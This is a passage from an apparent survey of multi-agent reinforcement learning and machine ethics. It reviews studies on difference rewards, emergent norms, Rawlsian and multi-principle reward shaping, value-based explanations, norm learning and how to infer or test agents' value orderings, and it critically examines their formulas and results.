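Q-learning agents normally explore less and make smaller corrections over time, which lets them settle on a policy. Chaput and colleagues switched off these reductions because an agent that has settled can't adapt, but in doing so they gave up the convergence that the 2023 guarantee depends on. According to *Learning behaviours*, a thesis chapter about the same algorithms, the design also makes it easy to modify or replace one part, such as a map, which is difficult with a deep neural network.

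In the hardest test, the reward changes twice:

- Until step 2,000, it depends only on avoiding over-consumption.
- From step 2,000, it is the average of the rewards for avoiding over-consumption and for equity, meaning that the buildings are equally comfortable.
- From step 6,000, it is the average of those two rewards and one for the building's own comfort.

Chaput and colleagues compared their algorithms with DDPG, a common deep learning method for continuous actions, and MADDPG, its multi-agent version with a shared critic. They ran each algorithm ten times in every setting, using either the average daily pattern of energy needs or a full year with its seasons. The scores are average rewards per step for the whole neighbourhood, and a perfect score is 1:

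| Setting | QSOM | QDSOM | DDPG | MADDPG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 buildings, daily pattern | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| 100 buildings, daily pattern | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| 26 buildings, full year | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| 100 buildings, full year | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.62 |

QSOM's advantage is statistically significant in all four settings, but it is less consistent when rewards never change. For example, DDPG does about as well on over-consumption in three of the four settings. QDSOM scores lower than QSOM throughout, even though its maps are designed for sudden change. Constant exploration and learning rates may therefore matter more than the type of map.

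A high score doesn't prove that the agents adapted, because it averages over the whole run, including the periods between changes. The first change may not require new behaviour. In another test with only this change, QSOM scored 0.90 with 26 buildings and the daily pattern, slightly more than the 0.88 it scored when the reward depended on over-consumption throughout. The second change is more demanding, because buildings can easily avoid over-consumption by using no energy, but they can't do that while also maintaining comfort. Comparing the agents with copies that stopped learning at step 6,000 would show how much they adapted.

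Having this many agents also makes it hard to work out how much each one contributed to the result. If every building got the same reward for the whole neighbourhood's equity, a selfish building would be rewarded for its neighbours' restraint. Chaput and colleagues therefore use *difference rewards*, which compare the neighbourhood's score with what it would have been if the building being rewarded had not acted.

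For equity, their formula simply leaves the building out of the comparison:

equity reward = equity of all buildings − equity of all the other buildings

Equity here is 1 minus the Hoover index, the share of total comfort that would have to be redistributed to make everyone equally comfortable. Suppose three buildings have comfort levels of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3. Equity is 0.81 for the three together, 1 without the uncomfortable building and 0.75 without one of the comfortable ones. Each building's reward is the equity of all three minus the equity without that building, so the uncomfortable building gets −0.19 and the comfortable ones get +0.06 each.

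If one of the comfortable buildings now shares energy, lowering its own comfort to 0.7 and raising the uncomfortable building's to 0.5, overall equity improves to 0.90, but the sharing building's reward falls from 0.06 to 0.05. This happens because the formula removes the building from the comparison but keeps the effect of the energy it shared, so the other two already score as more equal without it. To reward sharing, the designer would have to calculate how comfortable the others would have been without that energy.

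Three of the four algorithms still scored at least 0.99 when equity was the only reward, so sharing may not have been necessary in this simulation. An uncomfortable building can also improve equity by taking more energy for itself, and the formula rewards that.

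## Norms that agents form or pick up from one another

Agents that share an orchard for long enough also form norms that no designer wrote. Suppose the quick agent and the slow one keep meeting at the same tree. The quick one gets the apple every time, so eventually the slow one walks to another tree whenever it sees the quick one coming. Both now follow a stable rule, which a third agent that joins them could learn by watching.

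### When a habit counts as a norm

Abeywickrama, Griffiths and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of norms in interactions with complex rewards*, describe the life cycle of a norm in three stages. A norm enters the society (creation), spreads from agent to agent (propagation) and is accepted by part of the population (emergence). Researchers commonly use Kittock's threshold from the 1990s, under which a norm has emerged once at least 90% of the agents choose the same action.

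"Norm" has a looser sense here than in the earlier sections. A norm that emerges among agents may be only a regularity they expect of each other, with no punishment for breaking it. Some researchers call this a convention and reserve "norm" for rules that carry an obligation, but Abeywickrama and colleagues note that many use the two words interchangeably.

The 90% threshold requires all the agents in a society of four to behave the same way, but in a society of 200 it lets up to 20 behave differently, and those may be the agents the norm hurts. Agents that mostly meet their neighbours can also settle on local conventions, which may keep the whole society below 90% even though every neighbourhood has a firm rule.

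A norm can pass the threshold and still be poor. Abeywickrama and colleagues distinguish optimal norms, which bring the highest possible reward, from compatible norms, under which the agents' actions fit together but bring less reward. A norm can also be unjust. In the orchard, neither agent gains by abandoning the rule that the slow one gives way, even if the slow one goes hungry. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) mentions norms around gender roles as an example of human norms that don't always benefit society.

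### RAWL·E and the worst-off agent

Woodgate, Marshall and Ajmeri (2025), in *Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents*, share Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues' objection to learning what is right from what others already do. Their RAWL·E agents use *maximin*, a standard from the philosopher John Rawls that judges a society by how its worst-off member fares and aims to raise that minimum as high as possible.

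The agents forage for berries, which they can eat, carry or throw to each other. An agent's well-being is the number of days it has left to live:

well-being = (health + 0.1 × berries carried) / 0.01

Here 0.1 is the health gained from eating a berry and 0.01 is the health lost per time step. After each action, the agent's program compares the lowest well-being in the society before and after the action. The agent gets an extra reward of 0.4 if this minimum has risen, a penalty of 0.4 if it has fallen, and nothing extra if it is unchanged. Woodgate and colleagues compare the reward to happiness from helping others and the penalty to guilt.

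Suppose four agents have 30, 22, 14 and 6 days left, and the first throws a berry to the last. A berry adds ten days, so the giver drops to 20 and the receiver rises to 16. The minimum rises from 6 to 14, and the giver earns 0.4. Throwing the berry to the agent with 14 days would have earned nothing extra, because the minimum would still be 6. The same would be true if two agents were tied at 6 days and the giver fed only one of them.

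The agents also get 0.5 for any throw. A RAWL·E agent therefore gets 0.9 for throwing a berry to the worst-off agent, if that raises the minimum, and 0.8 for eating it. An ordinary agent gets 0.5 for throwing and 1.0 for eating. Woodgate and colleagues lowered the reward for eating to 0.8 so that RAWL·E agents wouldn't receive more reward overall. But at least when only the immediate reward counts, this change also makes eating less rewarding than giving, whereas at 1.0 eating would be more rewarding.

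How much this matters depends on the penalty, which the paper describes in two ways. In the formula, an agent is penalised only if the minimum falls. In the description of the experiment, an agent loses 0.4 if it could have raised the minimum but chose another action. Under the second description, eating while a neighbour starves would earn only 0.4, or 0.6 with the full reward for food, and giving would be better either way. Running RAWL·E agents with the full reward for food would settle the question.

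Each agent also keeps a record of its behaviours. A behaviour pairs a set of circumstances with an action, such as throwing a berry when the agent's own health is high and a neighbour's well-being is low. Its *fitness* is the number of times the agent has used it, multiplied by the reward and by a factor that shrinks as the behaviour ages. If the record grows too long, the program deletes the least fit behaviours. A behaviour becomes a norm when 90% of the agents have it in their records. The list of norms only describes what the society does, since the agents' decisions don't depend on it and nobody punishes an agent for departing from it.

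### What the berry harvest shows

The simulation has four agents and starts with 12 berries. In the *capabilities harvest*, tall agents can pick berries only from trees and short agents only from the ground. In the *allotment harvest*, each agent can pick only from its own plot, and some plots yield more than others. Woodgate and colleagues compared RAWL·E with a single baseline, a society of deep Q-learning agents that get the environment's rewards, including the one for throwing, but not the maximin reward. They tested each society in 2,000 episodes of up to 50 steps:

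| Average result | Capabilities, baseline | Capabilities, RAWL·E | Allotment, baseline | Allotment, RAWL·E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inequality of well-being (Gini index) | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Lowest well-being | 5.81 | 7.69 | 7.18 | 10.82 |
| Total well-being | 35.25 | 37.05 | 51.50 | 59.80 |
| Fewest berries eaten by any agent | 3.62 | 3.98 | 3.79 | 4.50 |
| Total berries eaten | 16.52 | 16.96 | 18.94 | 20.60 |
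| Steps survived | 38.07 | 40.50 | 47.36 | 48.19 |

In the allotments, RAWL·E halved inequality and raised the lowest well-being by half. The second result is less surprising, since the agents were rewarded for it. Berries eaten, a more independent measure, were also more evenly spread, with a Gini index of 0.06 instead of 0.14 in the allotments, but neither the total nor the smallest share improved significantly. Survival did improve significantly, but Woodgate and colleagues class the effect as negligible.

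Norms of throwing berries also became more common, and their average uses in the allotments rose from 26 to 42. They also applied more widely. In the capabilities harvest, one RAWL·E norm was to throw whenever one's own health is high, while the baseline's throwing norms had narrower conditions.

The settings listed for the simulation don't fit these results. An agent starts with a health of 5 and loses 0.01 per step, so it could live for 500 steps without eating. Episodes last at most 50 steps, yet many societies died out before the end. Either the runs used other settings or something else reduces the agents' health. The comparison between the two societies may well still hold after a correction, but the published code is a better starting point than the listed settings for anyone repeating the experiment.

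### When ethical principles conflict

Maximin is only one view of fairness. In *Combining Normative Ethics Principles to Learn Prosocial Behaviour*, Woodgate and Ajmeri (2025) developed agents called PriENE that combine it with egoism, utilitarianism and egalitarianism. The task reward represents egoism, the pursuit of one's own good. After every action, the agent also receives a positive, negative or neutral signal for each of the other three principles, and adds the mean of these signals to its task reward. The utilitarian signal is based on the society's total well-being, and the egalitarian signal on how far each agent is from the average.

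Suppose three agents have a well-being of 2, 6 and 10. The richest gives up 4, but much of the gift spoils and the poorest gains only 1, which leaves 3, 6 and 6. The total falls from 18 to 15, so the gift makes things worse by utilitarianism. The minimum rises and the agents end up closer to the average, so it makes things better by maximin and egalitarianism. If each principle gives a signal of +1 or −1, the mean is +1/3 and the agent learns to give.

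Woodgate and Ajmeri mention two other ways to combine the signals. If a single negative signal were enough to make the result negative, the agent would learn not to give. If the result matched the most common signal, giving would earn a full +1. The choice of rule can therefore matter as much as the choice of principles, and none of the four principles determines which rule is right.

They compared PriENE with societies that follow one principle each, in a harvest where each agent can collect only berries of one colour and some colours are scarcer than others. The results are averages over 1,000 episodes of up to 200 steps, and everything except survival is measured in berries:

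| Society | Inequality (Gini index) | Minimum | Total | Steps survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egoism | 0.43 | 2.06 | 69.12 | 95.08 |
| Utilitarianism | 0.48 | 1.96 | 77.14 | 100.55 |
| Maximin | 0.42 | 2.09 | 79.51 | 106.20 |
| Egalitarianism | 0.38 | 3.23 | 65.82 | 94.83 |
| PriENE | 0.37 | 2.81 | 78.64 | 106.85 |

Maximin agents hardly improve the minimum compared with egoists, although raising it is the sole aim of maximin. They do best on the total, which utilitarian agents are supposed to maximise. The smallest number of berries eaten didn't rise significantly in the RAWL·E results either. Rewarding an agent for following a principle evidently doesn't guarantee the intended outcome, especially when the reward is based on well-being but the outcome is measured in berries.

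PriENE comes first or second in every column, which makes it a good compromise. But Woodgate and Ajmeri call the results preliminary and report no measure of variation, so its 0.01 lead over egalitarianism on inequality may be due to chance. They also left social norms for future work, so we do not know which norms a PriENE society would form.

### Agents that weigh their users' values

RAWL·E and PriENE agents follow principles that their designers chose. An alternative is to ask the people concerned what they value. Ajmeri, Guo and colleagues (2020) did this in *Elessar* for phone apps that share their user's location. They regard compliance with norms as a weak standard for ethical behaviour, and their agents may break a norm that conflicts with another norm or with what people value.

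In their main example, a student called Frank is in Times Square with his uncle Harold. Frank has promised to let his mother know where he is, and he enjoys sharing his location publicly. Harold cares a lot about privacy and has forbidden Frank to reveal his location publicly. The app can share the location with everyone, with common friends or only with Frank's mother.

For each option, the app calculates how far it falls short of the best option on each person's values, on a scale from 0 to 1, and multiplies this by the weight of that value. The result is a *regret*. Harold's privacy has a weight of 4, Frank's pleasure and recognition have 2 each, and everything else has 1. The app then combines the total regret with the largest single regret. It rescales both so that the best option gets 0 and the worst gets 1, and takes a weighted average:

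Q = k × (rescaled total regret) + (1 − k) × (rescaled largest regret)

The option with the lowest Q is the best. With k = 0.5, the results are:

| Share with | Total regret | Largest regret | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 4.5 | 4 | 0.50 |
| Common friends | 6 | 4 | 1.00 |
| Frank's mother only | 5 | 2 | 0.17 |

Sharing with everyone has the lowest total regret but takes away Harold's privacy, so the app tells only Frank's mother. This choice depends on k, because sharing with everyone has Q = 1 − k and telling only the mother has Q = k/3. For any k above 0.75, the app would share with everyone, against Harold's wishes.

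Ajmeri and colleagues' formula uses the largest regret on any one value, although they present it as a safeguard for the worst-off person, in the spirit of Rawls. If only Frank's mother knows where he is, Frank has regrets of 2 for pleasure, 2 for recognition and 1 for security, or 5 in total. If everyone knows, Harold has a regret of 4 and Frank 0.5. The worst-off person's total is lower in the second case, so a maximin rule for people would share the location publicly. Many would still side with Harold because they think privacy deserves special protection, but that is a different principle.

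To test Elessar, Ajmeri and colleagues surveyed 58 university students about their attitudes to privacy and simulated 580 agents with these attitudes. The agents moved between eight kinds of place, from a library to a drug rehabilitation centre. The study compared Elessar with three baselines: one followed only the user's preferences, one the most restrictive preference of anyone present, and one the most common preference. The average experience was 1.305 with Elessar and 1.276 with the best baseline, which followed the most common preference. The worst experience in an interaction averaged −0.568 with Elessar and −1.138 with the best baseline on that measure, which followed only the user's preferences.

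The improvement for the worst-off is therefore much larger than the improvement on average, as the method intends. It also appeared in three other societies, where cautious, careful or carefree attitudes to privacy predominated. But these agents don't learn, and they already know the norms and everyone's values. They also take people's weights at face value, so a user could exaggerate to get their way. Ajmeri and colleagues acknowledge that unethical agents may exploit ethical ones.

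### Giving reasons for breaking a norm

An agent that breaks a norm for a good reason may still offend others who don't know the reason. *Value-Based Rationales Improve Social Experience* (Tzeng, Ajmeri and Singh, 2024) describes agents called Exanna that explain their actions with reasons chosen to suit both their own values and the listener's. In the paper's example, Bella comes to the office without a mask because there is no risk of infection and because masks give her eczema. Her colleague Alice also cares about health, so Bella mentions only the lack of risk and keeps her eczema private.

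The simulation has 200 agents, half of whom value only health and half only freedom. They move between homes, offices, parties, a park and a hospital, and decide whether to wear a mask when they meet someone. Each agent learns if-then rules, such as not wearing a mask with colleagues when there is no risk. After acting, it gives the observer the relevant rule as its reason but leaves out private facts that are unrelated to either agent's values. The observer adds the stated facts to its own beliefs and accepts the reason if it would have done the same in the actor's position. The actor's reward for acceptance ranges from 0.25 when the observer is a stranger to 1 when the observer is a relative, and rejection brings a penalty of the same size.

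Tzeng and colleagues compared Exanna with a society whose agents reveal everything and one whose agents reveal their whole decision rule. Observers accepted 60% of the reasons in the Exanna society and 58% in each of the others. The average social experience, which can range from −3 to 3, was 0.70 with Exanna, 0.59 with full disclosure and 0.62 with whole rules. Exanna agents withheld a quarter of their private information, while the others withheld almost none. The difference in privacy follows largely from the design, because agents that reveal everything can't score above zero on it.

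These figures don't show that value-based reasons are more persuasive, because the gain in social experience could come from agents breaking fewer norms rather than explaining their breaches better. Tzeng and colleagues observed that Exanna agents met with more disapproval at first, and then learned to depart from their own goals. One norm that emerged only in the Exanna society, by the 90% threshold, was to wear a mask in the office with colleagues even if one would rather not. An agent that withholds some of its reasons may find it harder to convince others and give in more often. Recording how often observers accept a reason for the same act, with and without the private facts, would separate these two possibilities.

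Values are also unusually simple in the main experiment, since each agent has only one and others can recognise it. In the full version of *Value-Based Rationales Improve Social Experience*, agents can hold mixed values, such as 0.7 for health and 0.3 for freedom. Exanna still did better than the other two societies, but social experience was worse than with single values, because an action that serves an agent's main value can harm its other one.

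### How a newcomer learns the norms

An agent that joins an existing society has to learn its norms, which other agents may be unable or unwilling to explain. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, 2024), the newcomer infers these norms from others' behaviour. The newcomer starts with a list of candidate norms, assigns each a low probability, assumes that everyone else knows the true norms, and looks for behaviour that self-interest alone doesn't explain.

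Suppose a newcomer to the orchard considers the rule that agents with ten or more apples leave the box alone, and gives it a probability of 0.1. It then sees a well-fed agent walk past a full box. To judge this evidence, it needs to know how likely the agent was to do so with and without the norm. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan assume that agents choose better actions more often, with probabilities proportional to e raised to the power of each action's expected return. If an apple from the box is worth 0.4 more than leaving it, an agent with no such norm leaves it with a probability of 1 / (1 + e^0.4), or 0.40. If breaking the norm costs 3.35, taking the apple is worth 2.95 less than leaving it, and the probability of leaving it is 0.95. Bayes' rule gives the new probability of the norm:

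(0.95 × 0.1) / (0.95 × 0.1 + 0.40 × 0.9) = 0.095 / 0.455 ≈ 0.21

One observation doubles the newcomer's belief in the norm. After six such observations, the probability passes 0.95, the level at which Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan count a norm as learned. If a well-fed agent then takes an apple, the probability falls to about 0.62.

Their experiment also takes place among apple trees, beside a river that agents have to keep clean. Three experienced agents followed five norms, including one that required cleaners to clean the river when it was more than 30% polluted and another that required farmers to pay the cleaners in apples. The newcomer considered 68 candidate norms. After 300 steps it had learned 83% of the five real norms on average, but only 32% of the norms it believed in were real. It therefore believed in about 13 norms, of which about four were real.

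Some of the false norms came from coincidence. The cleaners never let the river get very dirty, so the newcomer never saw anyone walk beside a very dirty river and concluded that doing so was forbidden. Others came from overlap between rules. In the orchard, a well-fed agent that leaves the box alone is evidence for the rule about agents with ten apples, but equally for a rule about agents with five. The newcomer updates its belief in each candidate as if it were the only norm, so it can end up believing both. It also missed a real norm, that farmers pay cleaners, because farmers had to chase the cleaners to pay them and often failed. Its final confidence in that norm was only about 0.4.

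An agent can also learn from what others punish. In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021), every agent sees all the punishments in the society but not the others' rewards or policies. Each agent uses these punishments to train a classifier that sorts behaviour into approved and disapproved, and it has a built-in motive to punish as the group does. Norms emerge in societies that contain such agents. Each punishment gives the other agents' classifiers another example, so agreement about what to punish can reinforce itself.

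Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan say that their method needs orders of magnitude less experience than learning from sanctions by trial and error. But their newcomer has a considerable head start, because it begins with a reasonably accurate model of its world and a list of rules that includes the right ones. Sanctions are more useful where agents lack such a model or do not want to comply, because a punishment is both evidence of a norm and a motive to follow it.

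With either method, newcomers learn to comply with whatever norm prevails. If the rule about well-fed agents in the calculation above were replaced with a rule that slow agents must leave the box to quick ones, the same six observations would take the newcomer to the same 95%, because the formula does not depend on whether the rule is fair. Likewise, a classifier trained in a society that punishes slow agents for touching the box would learn to label that behaviour as wrong, and the agent using the classifier would join in the punishment. The newcomer's behaviour would then be norm-compliant, but it would be value-aligned only if the society's norms already were.

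When Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan started with three learners and no established norms, the agents still converged on a shared set, but many of these norms served no purpose. Each agent tried out possible norms and took the others' experiments as evidence that the norms were real. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan suspect that the agents' built-in wish to comply was responsible, and note that such a wish can sustain even harmful norms. A designer could let agents infer norms this way and then check which norms promote the society's values before the agents adopt any.

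### Values that keep norms in place

A norm also has to outlast the agents that first followed it. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan simulated three generations of six agents, in which newcomers with no knowledge of the norms replaced agents that died. A prohibition on eating too many apples survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps, but obligations such as cleaning the river died out even when they lived for 600. Each obligation applied to only two of the six agents, so newcomers had few examples to learn from. The agents also chose again every ten steps which norms to follow, and often abandoned an obligation halfway through.

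Norms may last longer when values support them. In *Simulation with Values*, Heidari, Dignum and Jensen (2018) built a framework that translates Schwartz's abstract values into concrete ones and links these to actions, and used it to simulate a fishing village. In later simulations at Utrecht University, norms backed by the agents' values persisted and spread while the environment changed, even though nobody punished deviant behaviour. These norms changed or disappeared only when agents could no longer carry them out or began to rank their values differently. Without values, simulated norms tend to shift with every change in the surroundings, which makes them hard to distinguish from habits.

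In a village with a norm of sharing the catch, a villager who shares only because the neighbours do will stop when a bad season makes the neighbours stop, but one who values benevolence still has a reason to share. The others may later pick the norm up again from that villager. *The value of values and norms in social simulation* (Mercuur, Dignum and Jonker, 2019) reaches a similar view after comparing simulated agents with people in the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other can refuse, leaving both with nothing. The paper describes values as the static part of behaviour and norms as the dynamic part.

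A stable norm can still be unjust, because its stability depends on what the agents value. Power is one of Schwartz's ten values, and a village that ranked it highest could keep a norm that gives the best fishing grounds to the strongest family.

An agent that copies other agents' behaviour doesn't acquire their values. *Improving Confidence in the Estimation of Values and Norms* (2020) points out that an agent's values can conflict with the norms it has copied, and gives each agent a weight for combining the two. In the ultimatum game, an agent that values fairness but has learned from others to demand 80% of the money would ask for something between that and an even split. An agent that gives more weight to its values will follow an unfair norm less closely, but it will also follow a fair norm less closely if its values don't support it.

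## Test environments that tell value orderings apart

An agent's behaviour can show which value ordering it has learned only where the ordering affects that behaviour. A *discriminating environment* is a test environment in which at least two value orderings prescribe different outcomes. An outcome may be an action, a policy or, with several agents, an equilibrium.

An environment can meet this definition and still be a poor test. Suppose an agent in the orchard should feed a starving neighbour under one value ordering and keep gathering apples under another. If agents can't see each other's stocks, they may behave the same way under both orderings. Even if the agents learn exactly the behaviour each ordering prescribes, an experimenter who counts only broken norms will miss the difference if there are none in either case.

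The designer therefore has to check whether the orderings prescribe different outcomes, whether a learner can reach those outcomes, and whether they score differently on the metric. A designer who can work out the prescribed outcomes in advance can check the metric without any training, by scoring those outcomes and comparing the scores. Metrics do fail in practice. For example, the total ethical return in the rich society of the Ethical Gathering Game didn't show that the inefficient agent had become much worse off.

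### Six orderings, three outcomes

The environment that illustrated ethical embedding has only one state and four actions, so it is small enough to check completely. For values 1, 2 and 3, the rewards are (5, 4, −1) for a1, (1, −2, 8) for a2, (4, 3, 8) for a3 and (5, 3, 2) for a4.

The last column of the table shows what happens if a designer skips the embedding and weights the three values 3, 2 and 1, from highest-ranked to lowest.

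| Value ordering | Prescribed action | Reason | Action chosen with weights 3, 2 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | a1 | ties with a4 on value 1, better on value 2 | a3 |
| 1, 3, 2 | a4 | ties with a1 on value 1, better on value 3 | a3 |
| 2, 1, 3 | a1 | best on value 2 | a3 |
| 2, 3, 1 | a1 | best on value 2 | a3 |
| 3, 1, 2 | a3 | ties with a2 on value 3, better on value 1 | a3 |
| 3, 2, 1 | a3 | ties with a2 on value 3, better on value 2 | a3 |

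The six orderings yield only three outcomes. A learner that ignores the ordering and always picks a1 is right for three of the six orderings. A learner that uses only the top value and breaks ties at random averages four out of six, because it is always right when value 2 comes first and right half the time otherwise. A score of 67% is therefore not evidence that a learner uses the whole ordering.

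The simple weights always select a3, which is correct for only two orderings. One of these is 3, 1, 2, the ordering that Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues use in their example, so testing only that ordering would not reveal the errors on the others.

Experimenters should therefore report results for each ordering separately. An average also depends on which orderings they include. The learner that always picks a1 would score 100% if they tested only the three orderings that prescribe a1, and zero if they tested only the other three. A table of how often a learner chose each action under each ordering would expose both this learner and the simple weights.

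A learner with a single reward can reach all three outcomes, since the three actions lie in the convex hull. The hardest to reach is a4, which scores highest only if value 1 weighs more than six times as much as value 3, and value 3 weighs more than a third as much as value 2. With weights of 7, 1 and 1, a4 scores 40, a3 scores 39 and a1 scores 38.

### Building in the right conflicts

A test environment can tell two value orderings apart only if the values conflict in states that the agent reaches. On the simulated street from the section on embedding, one policy is perfect for both safety and comfort, so swapping these two values changes nothing if both rank above achievement. A street where roadworks sometimes force the car to choose between a bump and a pedestrian would tell the two orderings apart.

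The conflict also has to come up often enough. If roadworks block the street on 1% of journeys, a test of 100 journeys has a 37% chance of including no blocked street, so it is better to start some test journeys in front of the roadworks. The agent must also have met such conflicts in training, or the test will measure how it copes with surprises.

To separate two value orderings, a test environment needs a situation in which they prescribe different actions. Three values have six orderings, which form 15 pairs, and the four actions separate 11 of them. They don't separate 3, 1, 2 from 3, 2, 1, for example, because a2 and a3 tie on value 3 and a3 is better on both of the other values. If a2 earned 4 on value 2 instead of −2, the ordering 3, 2, 1 would prescribe a2, while 3, 1, 2 would still prescribe a3. The ordering 2, 3, 1 would also prescribe a2, since a1 and a2 would tie on value 2. The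 environment would then separate 13 pairs, and a learner that always picked the same action would be right for at most two of the six orderings.

The number of orderings grows quickly, from 6 for three values to 24 for four and 120 for five. Five values give 7,140 pairs of orderings, but the designer can tell all the orderings apart with one situation for each pair of values, in which those two values conflict and the options tie on all the others. This works because any two orderings rank at least one pair of values in opposite order. Three values therefore take three situations, and five take ten.

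A single state can also separate all six orderings if it offers six actions, with the rewards (2, 1, 0), (2, 0, 1), (1, 2, 0), (0, 2, 1), (1, 0, 2) and (0, 1, 2). Each ordering then prescribes a different action. For instance, the ordering 1, 2, 3 prescribes the action with rewards (2, 1, 0), and 1, 3, 2 prescribes the one with (2, 0, 1). A learner that always picks the same action is right for only one of the six orderings.

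But the weights 3, 2 and 1 also pass this test for every ordering. Under the ordering 1, 2, 3, they give (2, 1, 0) a total of 8 and every other action at most 7, and the other orderings work the same way. So the test can distinguish the orderings from one another, but not a strict ordering from a mild preference. That requires a trade-off in which one action gains a lot on a lower value and loses a little on a higher one. The simple weights fail on the original four actions because those include such a trade-off, with a3 earning 1 less than a1 on value 1 but 9 more on value 3.

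With several agents, the same value ordering can lead to different outcomes. In the example of the fallen branch, if the two agents rank the rescue above their own effort, both going and both staying are equilibria. If they rank their own effort first, both stay. So a rescue rules out that ordering, but a neighbour who remains trapped is compatible with either one.

The experimenter needs to train new agents several times under each ordering, because a difference between two single runs may only reflect which equilibrium the agents happened to find. Suppose agents who rank the rescue first learn to go in half of all training runs. One run in which they stay is then weak evidence, but ten in a row would have a probability of about one in a thousand, so something other than chance would probably be responsible. In small games, the designer can also compute all the equilibria beforehand and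 list which orderings are compatible with each.

### Recovering the ordering from behaviour

An observer can infer information about an agent's value ordering from which of the four actions it chooses. If the agent chooses a4, its ordering must be 1, 3, 2. If it chooses a3, the observer learns only that value 3 comes first, and if it chooses a1, three orderings remain possible. Orderings are therefore hard to infer in an environment where different orderings often lead to the same action.

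*Value-system learning* attempts this inference automatically. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) represents an agent's value system as a set of weights, so the agent makes trade-offs instead of following a strict order. In one example, a driver chooses between a city route, which scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, and a highway, which scores −2.1 and −1.2. If efficiency weighs twice as much as sustainability, the city route totals −5.6 and the highway −5.4, so the driver takes the highway. A strict order with efficiency first would prescribe the city route.

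The method first has to learn what each value means in the environment, which Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues call its *grounding*. For each value, it receives pairs of routes and a number between 0 and 1 for how much better the first route is. For routes with scores A and B, this number is

y = e^A / (e^A + e^B)

Comparing the city route with the highway gives 0.57 for efficiency and 0.31 for sustainability, where 0.5 would mean a tie. A neural network then learns a reward function for each value that reproduces these numbers. It has to learn how much better a route is, not just which is better, because the size of the difference can change the choice. The highway's reward is 0.8 higher for sustainability and 0.3 lower for efficiency, so the highway is preferred even when efficiency counts double. If the network learned a sustainability advantage of only 0.5, the same weights would favour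 the city route.

The next step is *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers an agent's rewards from its behaviour. The program starts with arbitrary weights, computes the policy that suits them, and compares how often this policy and the observed agent take each action in each state. It then adjusts the weights to reduce the difference and repeats.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested the method in two simulations. In Firefighters, which has 1,200 states, an agent fights a fire in a high-rise building. Its values are professionalism (following good practice) and proximity (saving lives even at great personal risk). In Roadworld, drivers cross a 714-segment part of the Shanghai road network and care about sustainability, comfort and efficiency.

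In Firefighters, the program recovered the weights of six simulated agents to within 0.002. As the weight of professionalism rose from 0 to 1, the agents' average score for professionalism rose steadily from about 4.2 to 4.9, and their average score for proximity fell steadily from 3.5 to 2.9.

In Roadworld, the program reproduced the drivers' routes exactly but often got the weights wrong. These are three of the ten drivers, with learned weights averaged over ten runs:

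| True weights (sustainability, comfort, efficiency) | Learned weights | Correct predictions for random pairs of routes |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.33, 0.67 | 0.15, 0.41, 0.45 | 95% |
| 0, 0.67, 0.33 | 0.13, 0.70, 0.18 | 98% |
| 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 0.54, 0.32, 0.14 | 98% |

The program's estimate for the driver in the first row gives weight to sustainability, although the driver gives it none. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues explain that sustainability and efficiency are correlated, because cars use less fuel on faster roads. Moving weight from one to the other therefore hardly changes the best route. If the two values gave identical rewards on every road, only the sum of their weights would affect the choice of route, and no amount of observation could show which value the driver ranked higher.

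Even without a correlation, a wide range of weights may fit the same behaviour. The driver in the earlier example takes the highway whenever efficiency weighs less than about 2.7 times as much as sustainability. An observer who sees this choice can't tell whether efficiency weighs twice as much as sustainability or half as much.

This probably helps explain why Firefighters was easier. The drivers always take the best route, but the firefighters choose at random, favouring better actions, so even a small change in the weights changes how often they take each action. A driver who chose this way, with weights that add up to 1, would take the highway on 52% of trips if efficiency weighed twice as much, and on 61% if it weighed half as much. An observer could tell these drivers apart after enough trips. Occasional mistakes therefore make an agent's values easier to infer, provided the observer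 knows how the agent makes them.

The learned weights reproduce the order of the true weights better than their size. In all ten rows of the Roadworld results, wherever the true weights rank one value above another, the learned weights do too. But the margin in the first row is small, at 0.45 for efficiency and 0.41 for comfort, so some of the ten runs may have reversed the two.

Even when the weights are in the correct order, that order may not be the agent's value ordering, as the example of the weights 4, 4 and 1 for the four actions showed. The weights also depend on the scale of the rewards, so Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues brought the three values in Roadworld to similar scales.

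Wrong weights also matter once circumstances change. The weights learned for the first driver lead to the same routes as the true ones, but they rank one in twenty random pairs of routes in the wrong order. If the city closed some roads, a program that relied on these weights might recommend a detour the driver would not choose.

Real observers would find the task harder because they would see only a limited sample of the agents' journeys, whereas the program in these tests compared its policy with the agents' complete policies. The method also assumes that everyone in the society understands each value roughly the same way, and that people choose mainly according to their values. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't yet tested it with real data on sequences of decisions.

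### From one agent to a society

A society may contain many value systems, so *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) sorts agents into groups, each with its own set of weights and its own policy. The algorithm alternates between assigning each agent to the group whose weights best predict its preferences and adjusting each group's weights to fit its members. Meanwhile, it trains the policies and has agents compare new examples of the resulting behaviour.

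Creating the test societies involved trying 50 evenly spaced sets of weights in each of two environments. In a smaller version of Firefighters, these produced only five different Pareto-optimal outcomes. In the Multivalued Car environment, where Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues had studied safety, comfort and achievement, they produced 14. Most of the 50 value systems therefore can't be told apart by the behaviour they produce, especially in Firefighters.

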